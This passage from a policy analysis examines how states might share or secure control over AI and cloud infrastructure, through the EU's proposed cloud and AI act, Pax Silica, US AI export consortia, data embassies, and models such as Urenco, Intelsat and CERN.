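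CCIA argues almost the opposite, saying that the act excludes trusted companies because of where they are headquartered and that leaving the assessments to governments would split the single market 27 ways. The second complaint is weaker because states already have different rules, such as France's national label for secure clouds, and common criteria would let one audit count everywhere. Governments could still choose different levels for the same kind of service, but the Commission's guidance and its power to override them should limit that.

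Warso and Irion think American hyperscalers could reach level 2 through "sovereign cloud" arrangements, while Peters reports CCIA's view that foreign companies would fail the sovereignty levels by default. The text supports a strict reading. It requires that foreign access and disruption be "prevented", and no American company can promise to disobey a valid American order, so a company could pass only by making itself technically unable to carry one out. The Commission also writes that the hyperscalers' current sovereign products don't solve the main problem. But level 2 expressly admits foreign-controlled providers, which would be odd if none could ever qualify. Auditors paid by the providers would decide much of this.

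Open Future also objects that the act doesn't clearly forbid training foreign-operated AI on data that customers put into a service. From level 2 upwards, the act bans such training on data "generated by using the audited service", so a summary of a patient's history that the service produced would be protected, but the original record might not be. Under the guidance, auditors should look for contracts that limit the use of data to delivering the service, which partly closes the gap. An explicit ban would be safer and wouldn't burden honest providers.

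The Commission argues that a graded approach is proportionate because most public services don't need the highest levels, and that the EU should be able to act alone where necessary while staying open to partners. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, likewise describes the act as based on risk rather than on excluding foreigners. That fits levels 1 and 2, but levels 3 and 4 exclude companies because of who controls them.

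Trade law explains part of the design. The EU has promised foreign companies access to many public contracts under a World Trade Organization agreement, and the Commission relies on the agreement's exception for protecting public order. Warso and Irion want to remove the public-order condition for higher levels, or at least define it broadly. Removing it would let more public bodies demand European control, but it would also weaken the EU's best defence against claims of discrimination. A broad definition looks like the better option.

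Warso and Irion also want an independent board of national authorities to settle disputes, because the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure. Their argument is most convincing for the approval of foreign countries, because the Commission negotiates trade with Washington and could face demands to approve the United States in return for lower tariffs. They also recommend publishing an assessment of each condition, which would make such a bargain harder to hide.

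### Where the act stands

Unlike the EuroHPC amendment, the act needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. Either can change the text, and they usually settle their differences in negotiations with the Commission. On 18 November 2026, a briefing from Parliament's research service still listed the proposal as legislation in progress.

The general aim has strong political support. In December 2025 the Council called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. A week before the briefing's update, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. Agreement on the details will be harder. EU governments have argued for years over a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, largely because France wanted it to require protection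 from foreign law and several other countries did not. The certificate still doesn't exist, although the act would use it from level 2 upwards.

Even if the act were agreed quickly and entered into force in July 2027, its rules would not apply until July 2028, the deadline for the first risk assessments. A health ministry that had to change its cloud provider could then take up to 12 more months, so the assistant used in its clinics might stay with its current provider until the middle of 2029.

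## What other ways of sharing control exist?

EU members can pool control over clouds because they already have a common parliament, court and executive. Other countries have fewer shared institutions to build on, but they can join a coalition led by a supplier, keep machines abroad under legal immunity, own a technology jointly, or work together to test models that none of them owns. The value of an arrangement depends on who decides, who pays, where the machines are, whether one member can stop the service, and what happens when a member leaves.

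### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build AI supply chains, from minerals to models, that depend less on China. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, has no voting rule, budget or procedure for leaving. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but the text does not define access or trust. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* notes that the declaration is non-binding and has no enforcement mechanism.

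A promise this loose is easy to sign, and the coalition grew quickly. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke structure in which each member also makes its own agreements with the United States. This lets Washington draw on each partner's strengths, but it also leaves the members without a forum where they could outvote Washington.

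Britain was already a member of the coalition when the United States cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, and it got no exemption. The EU joined on 25 June, while Europeans were still waiting for the model to come back (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). At the same summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The signatories thus made a political commitment about their own rules without getting a firm commitment on supply in return.

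In November ten members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, coordinate against economic coercion and set up five working groups. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

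Little money has followed so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund; EuroHPC has more than thirty times as much. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system that verifies cargo, starting in Panama. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg divided the initiative's work into membership, policy and projects. The initiative has made much more progress on membership than on projects.

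### The Philippine site

Pax Silica's first physical project is a 4,000-acre industrial hub planned for New Clark City, north of Manila. Beltran's *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* relayed reports that it would operate under American common law. Other reports said American staff would have diplomatic immunity. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency in charge of the land, answered in May: "That's their request but we did not agree to that" (The Next Web, *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*).

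According to Munoz in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance*, Helberg later said the reports had taken matters out of context. Munoz writes that the two sides agreed to do without both immunity and extraterritorial law. Philippine courts would so have jurisdiction over the site. Investors would get other protections, including leases of up to 99 years under Philippine law and two rent-free years for planning.

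Helberg told reporters in May that the investments had "to outlive administrations in both of our countries". Less than four weeks later, the US government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. Foreign customers of American AI do not have the kind of assurance that American investors were asking the Philippines to give.

Munoz puts the hub's expected power needs at 5,000 megawatts, more than a third of peak demand on the island of Luzon. China's State Grid owns 40% of the company that runs the national grid, so a project meant to reduce reliance on China might draw its electricity through a partly Chinese-owned network unless it builds its own supply. Maxwell cites government estimates that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day and reports fears that the project will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

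Supporters point to the expected jobs and investment. *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites Senate hearing estimates of about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years. President Ferdinand Marcos promised "quality jobs" in a July speech, which *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026) reported alongside warnings about lost sovereignty. These gains are still forecasts, and President Trump visited Manila in November without signing a deal on the hub. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) reports that officials still hoped for a legal framework by the end of the year. Smith supports the protesters' demand that the government publish a draft first. Many of the protesters remember that the Philippine Senate voted in 1991 to end the American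 military bases.

If factories do open in New Clark City, the Philippines could gain some bargaining power. A packaging plant there might give it a weaker form of the power that China had over Nexperia's customers, provided the plant's customers could not quickly move the work elsewhere.

### Buying the American stack

Pax Silica's members are governments, but in the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer complete AI systems to foreign buyers with the US government's backing. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group, or consortium, to cover hardware and cloud services, data, models, security and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind a closed model. An open-weight model can come from Switzerland,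 for example, if an American company installs and supports it, but it cannot come from China.

Under the American AI Exports Program, a non-US company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases and only in its own country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could provide the model in a package for France but not in one for Kenya.

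Companies submitted 78 applications to the US Commerce Department's AI export scheme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that in November the department chose 33 consortia under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM. By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". A second route was due to open on 30 November for consortia formed around a specific foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the buyer wants.

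Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described the programme as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" in a press release from the International Trade Administration. On this view, a country gains sovereignty by buying American technology and using it for its own ends, but how much control it gains depends on what it buys. A ministry that bought the machines outright and ran an open-weight model in its own building could read its own data and keep the service going without the seller. It would gain very little control if it only bought access to a closed model on an American cloud. Applicants have to explain who will own and operate the system, but the rules don't require the buyer to do either.

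Under the rules, selection also does not guarantee an export licence, let alone replacement chips five years later. The consortia may, however, get their exports reviewed sooner. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) mentions priority export reviews, which became more valuable in November, when sales of advanced chips to Malaysian and Brazilian companies began to need a licence.

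GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, suggests that either Washington has no clear idea what the programme is for, or it is an aggressive trade policy that could make access to scarce chips conditional on buying everything else from American companies too. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that officials may simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The list of winners gives some support to that worry, since it includes Microsoft and IBM, which foreign governments already know well. Bundling is still a risk for buyers, because a country that takes all five layers from one consortium may have to replace them all if it falls out with Washington.

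### Data embassies

Luxembourg gave Estonia something close to the immunity that the Philippines refused to grant. Under a June 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases, such as its land and population registers, on servers it controls in a Luxembourg government data centre. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonian officials wanted the state to keep working even if an attacker disabled its systems at home or occupied its territory.

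The Vienna Convention of 1961 protects an embassy's premises and archives, but a server room with no diplomats is not clearly an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote similar protections for Estonia's servers into a separate treaty. Luxembourg's police may not enter the Estonian area without consent, and its courts may not order a search or seizure there. The area is still Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has in effect agreed not to use part of its authority over it.

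This immunity binds only Luxembourg. If an American company supplied the software, an American court could still give that company orders, and the US government could still stop its updates. The treaty also can't prevent Luxembourg from cutting the power, in which case Estonia would have a legal claim but its servers there would stop working. The risk to Estonia is small, though, because the originals stay in Estonia, and it would lose access to its data only if both copies were unavailable at the same time.

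A health ministry could protect its AI in the same way, by putting its own accelerators in such a room, loading an open-weight model and keeping a second copy of the patient database there. The immunity would cover requests to the model and its answers as well as the stored records. This arrangement would not help the ministry buy the next generation of chips.

Saudi Arabia wants to sell this kind of protection. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three types of hub. A private hub would serve one foreign government under a treaty, much as in Luxembourg. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the foreign country's law. A virtual hub would let an ordinary cloud provider hold foreign customers' data under the law of a country that the Saudi authorities had approved.

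Foreign law would matter most in a virtual hub, but it would also be least secure there, because the customer would rely mainly on a Saudi statute that the Saudi government could amend. Under a treaty, the government would have to break its word to another state to remove the protection. If a French bank used a virtual hub run by an American cloud company, Saudi Arabia would have agreed to let French law govern the data, but the United States could still claim jurisdiction over the company. American export rules would also apply to the chips.

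### Urenco, Intelsat and CERN

States have sometimes gone further and owned a technology together. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did so in 1970 with the Treaty of Almelo, which covers centrifuges for enriching uranium. These can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and two German utilities share the rest. Managers run the business, while a committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on sensitive matters such as transferring the technology.

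Urenco succeeded commercially and now has close to a third of the world's enrichment capacity. The veto sometimes caused friction. In 1978 the Dutch annoyed the other partners by holding up a contract to supply Brazil over worries about nuclear weapons. Leaving is also hard. Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its share, but a sale needed its partners' cooperation and never took place.

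Urenco's partners failed to keep their centrifuge designs secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco later supplied a plant in New Mexico on "black box" terms, so the United States hosts the machines but the Europeans keep the design secret. A country that hosts a closed AI model is in much the same position as the United States.

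Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, shared costs according to use. A country that carried 10% of the traffic provided about 10% of the capital and had about 10% of the votes. If its share of the traffic fell, it got some of its capital back from members whose traffic had grown. At first the American company Comsat held 61% of the shares and managed the whole system. The other members disliked this, and permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes.

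Important decisions then needed the support of at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes. A member with 40% of the votes could block a decision under this rule, since the others had only 60%. But a decision also passed if all but three board members supported it, whatever their shares. The largest user therefore had great influence but could not veto a decision alone. By contrast, the European Commission can block any decision about a EuroHPC machine.

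Intelsat grew to more than 140 member countries before they privatised it in 2001. Owning it jointly did not free them from depending on American rockets. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie in the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Joint owners of an AI data centre would depend on Nvidia in a similar way, and developing a replacement might take them at least as long as Ariane took.

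CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, uses the simplest rules. Each of its 25 member states has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and members pay roughly in proportion to national income. CERN can publish its results because nobody has to keep particle physics secret, so a country that leaves loses its vote and its privileges but keeps the knowledge. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

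### A joint laboratory for AI

Several writers have proposed a "CERN for AI" or an "Airbus for AI" for middle powers, states with money and skilled people but no leading AI developer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that like-minded countries should cooperate on AI so they do not have to choose between great powers and hyperscalers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has estimated that a European-led laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. If ten countries split that equally, each would pay a little over €1 billion a year, which is close to CERN's annual budget. By comparison, Amazon alone invested more than $100 billion in 2025.

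Speed is a harder problem than money. Leading AI supercomputers double in performance about every nine months, so if a group of states ordered a machine equal to the leader and took *t* months to get it running, its share of the leader's performance on opening day would be

share = 2^(−t/9)

The share is 54% after eight months, about the time between Intelsat's founding agreement and its first satellite, and 6% after three years. It would be almost zero after 14 years, the time CERN's Large Hadron Collider took from approval to first operation. Intelsat was quick because Comsat had ordered the satellite before the partners signed. The partners got this fast start by accepting American management, and then spent years negotiating to end it.

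Members could avoid part of this delay by agreeing on the laboratory's site, electricity and funding first and choosing the chips last. Intelsat's rules on capital would also suit chips better than a single large payment, because members would keep adjusting their shares as the machines aged. But replacing €10 billion of hardware every five years costs an average of €2 billion a year before any expansion, and parliaments are more willing to fund a new laboratory than to keep paying for replacement processors.

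Urenco's unanimity rule would work badly for AI models. Its committee could take months over an export because the centrifuges would still be useful afterwards, but an AI developer may have to decide several times a year whether to release a model. If each government is 95% likely to approve a release, and they decide independently, three governments will all approve it 86% of the time and ten only 60%. A majority vote would be quicker, but it could leave a government legally responsible at home for a model it had opposed.

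The partners would also have to decide whether to publish the weights. If they did, as CERN does with its results, every member could keep a copy even after leaving. Countries that paid nothing would have a copy too, so the members would need some other return, such as training in their own languages or time on the machines. If the partners kept the weights secret, they would have to guard them as strictly as Urenco guards its centrifuge technology, and the weights would be easier to steal than the technology Khan took because they are just a file.

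Encryption could enforce some of the partners' agreement, an approach that might be called programmable sovereignty. The partners could encrypt the weights and divide the key into *n* parts, one for each partner, so that the machines can load the model only when at least *k* partners supply their parts. Any *k* partners can start the model, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by withholding their parts. With five partners and *k* = 3, any three can start the model, and three are also needed to block it. With *k* = 5, each partner has a veto.

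This would make a voting rule harder to break, since a dissenting minister could not order an engineer to ignore it. But the host government could still turn off the electricity. Once the weights are in memory, the partners also have to trust the chip's protections, which attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat. And the partners could not use a key to make Nvidia deliver new chips.

The partners could choose a much smaller project and share a reserve of AI capacity. Since the 1970s, members of the International Energy Agency have had to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and they have agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. Similarly, six countries of equal size could each keep 20% of their AI capacity free. If one lost its service, the other five could together replace all of it, so each would pay for only a fifth of a full backup. This would work well after a fire, a bankruptcy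 or a quarrel with one supplier, but badly if the same American order affected all six, unless the spare machines ran models that nobody can withdraw.

### Testing without sharing machines

Governments have found it easier to share tests of AI models than to share computing hardware. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the public bodies that examine AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

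Each institute pays for its own staff and uses its own computers, and none can impose decisions on another. In a first exercise in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. This arrangement suits a small institute, which can contribute tests in one language and learn from the results in nine others. Good tests also stay useful longer than chips, although developers' models eventually become too capable for them.

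Testing helps a government make better-informed rules and choose suppliers, but gives it no power over whether the service runs. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but to test a closed one, the institutes need consent from the developer and possibly from the developer's government, as Britain's institute learned in September 2026.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Where the machines stand | Can one member stop it? | When a member leaves |
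|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Each government for itself | Governments and private investors | Wherever companies build | The US can withhold its technology | No set procedure |
| American AI Exports Program | The US selects sellers; buyers sign contracts | The buyer, perhaps with US loans | As the contract says | The US can refuse licences | The buyer needs a new supplier |
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia | Estonia | Luxembourg | Luxembourg could, by breaking the treaty | Estonia keeps the originals |
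| Urenco | Managers; three governments, unanimously, on sensitive matters | The company, from sales | Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the US | Each government can block a technology transfer | Partners have a say over any sale |
| Intelsat, 1973 to 2001 | Votes according to use | Members, according to use | In orbit | No | The member gets its capital back |
| CERN | One vote per state | Members, according to income | France and Switzerland | Only a host, by force | The results stay public |
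| Testing network | Each institute for itself | Each institute | Each institute's own country | A developer or its government can refuse access | The institute loses the joint work |

### Pooling or spreading

A country can also protect itself without partners by using suppliers from rival powers, as Malaysia does with American and Chinese clouds. Suppose a ministry thinks each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. A joint laboratory would cost more and take longer to reduce the risk as much.

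The risks are probably not independent, however, because each supplier's government may object to the other supplier. The Emirati company G42 had to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft would invest, and no consortium in the American export programme may use a Chinese-owned company even to install its systems. In a serious crisis, Washington or Beijing might make a customer choose between the two suppliers. Using two suppliers also gives two foreign governments a legal claim on data, and the ministry's engineers have to maintain two systems.

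Spreading purchases across suppliers works best for models and clouds, where rivals exist and a prepared customer can switch in days. It works poorly for advanced chips, because Huawei cannot yet supply many foreign buyers. Pooling chip orders with other states would at least get more attention from Nvidia, though it would not persuade a US government that had decided to refuse a licence. Pooling also suits long-lasting resources, such as tests, language data, trained engineers and sites with a grid connection.

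The health ministry in the example could combine the two. It and its counterpart in a neighbouring country might each host three of the other's servers under a treaty like Estonia's, with an open-weight model already loaded and tested. Each ministry would own its machines and could read its own records. Either could leave by collecting its servers, and the agreement would not need a common budget, a voting rule or a new laboratory.
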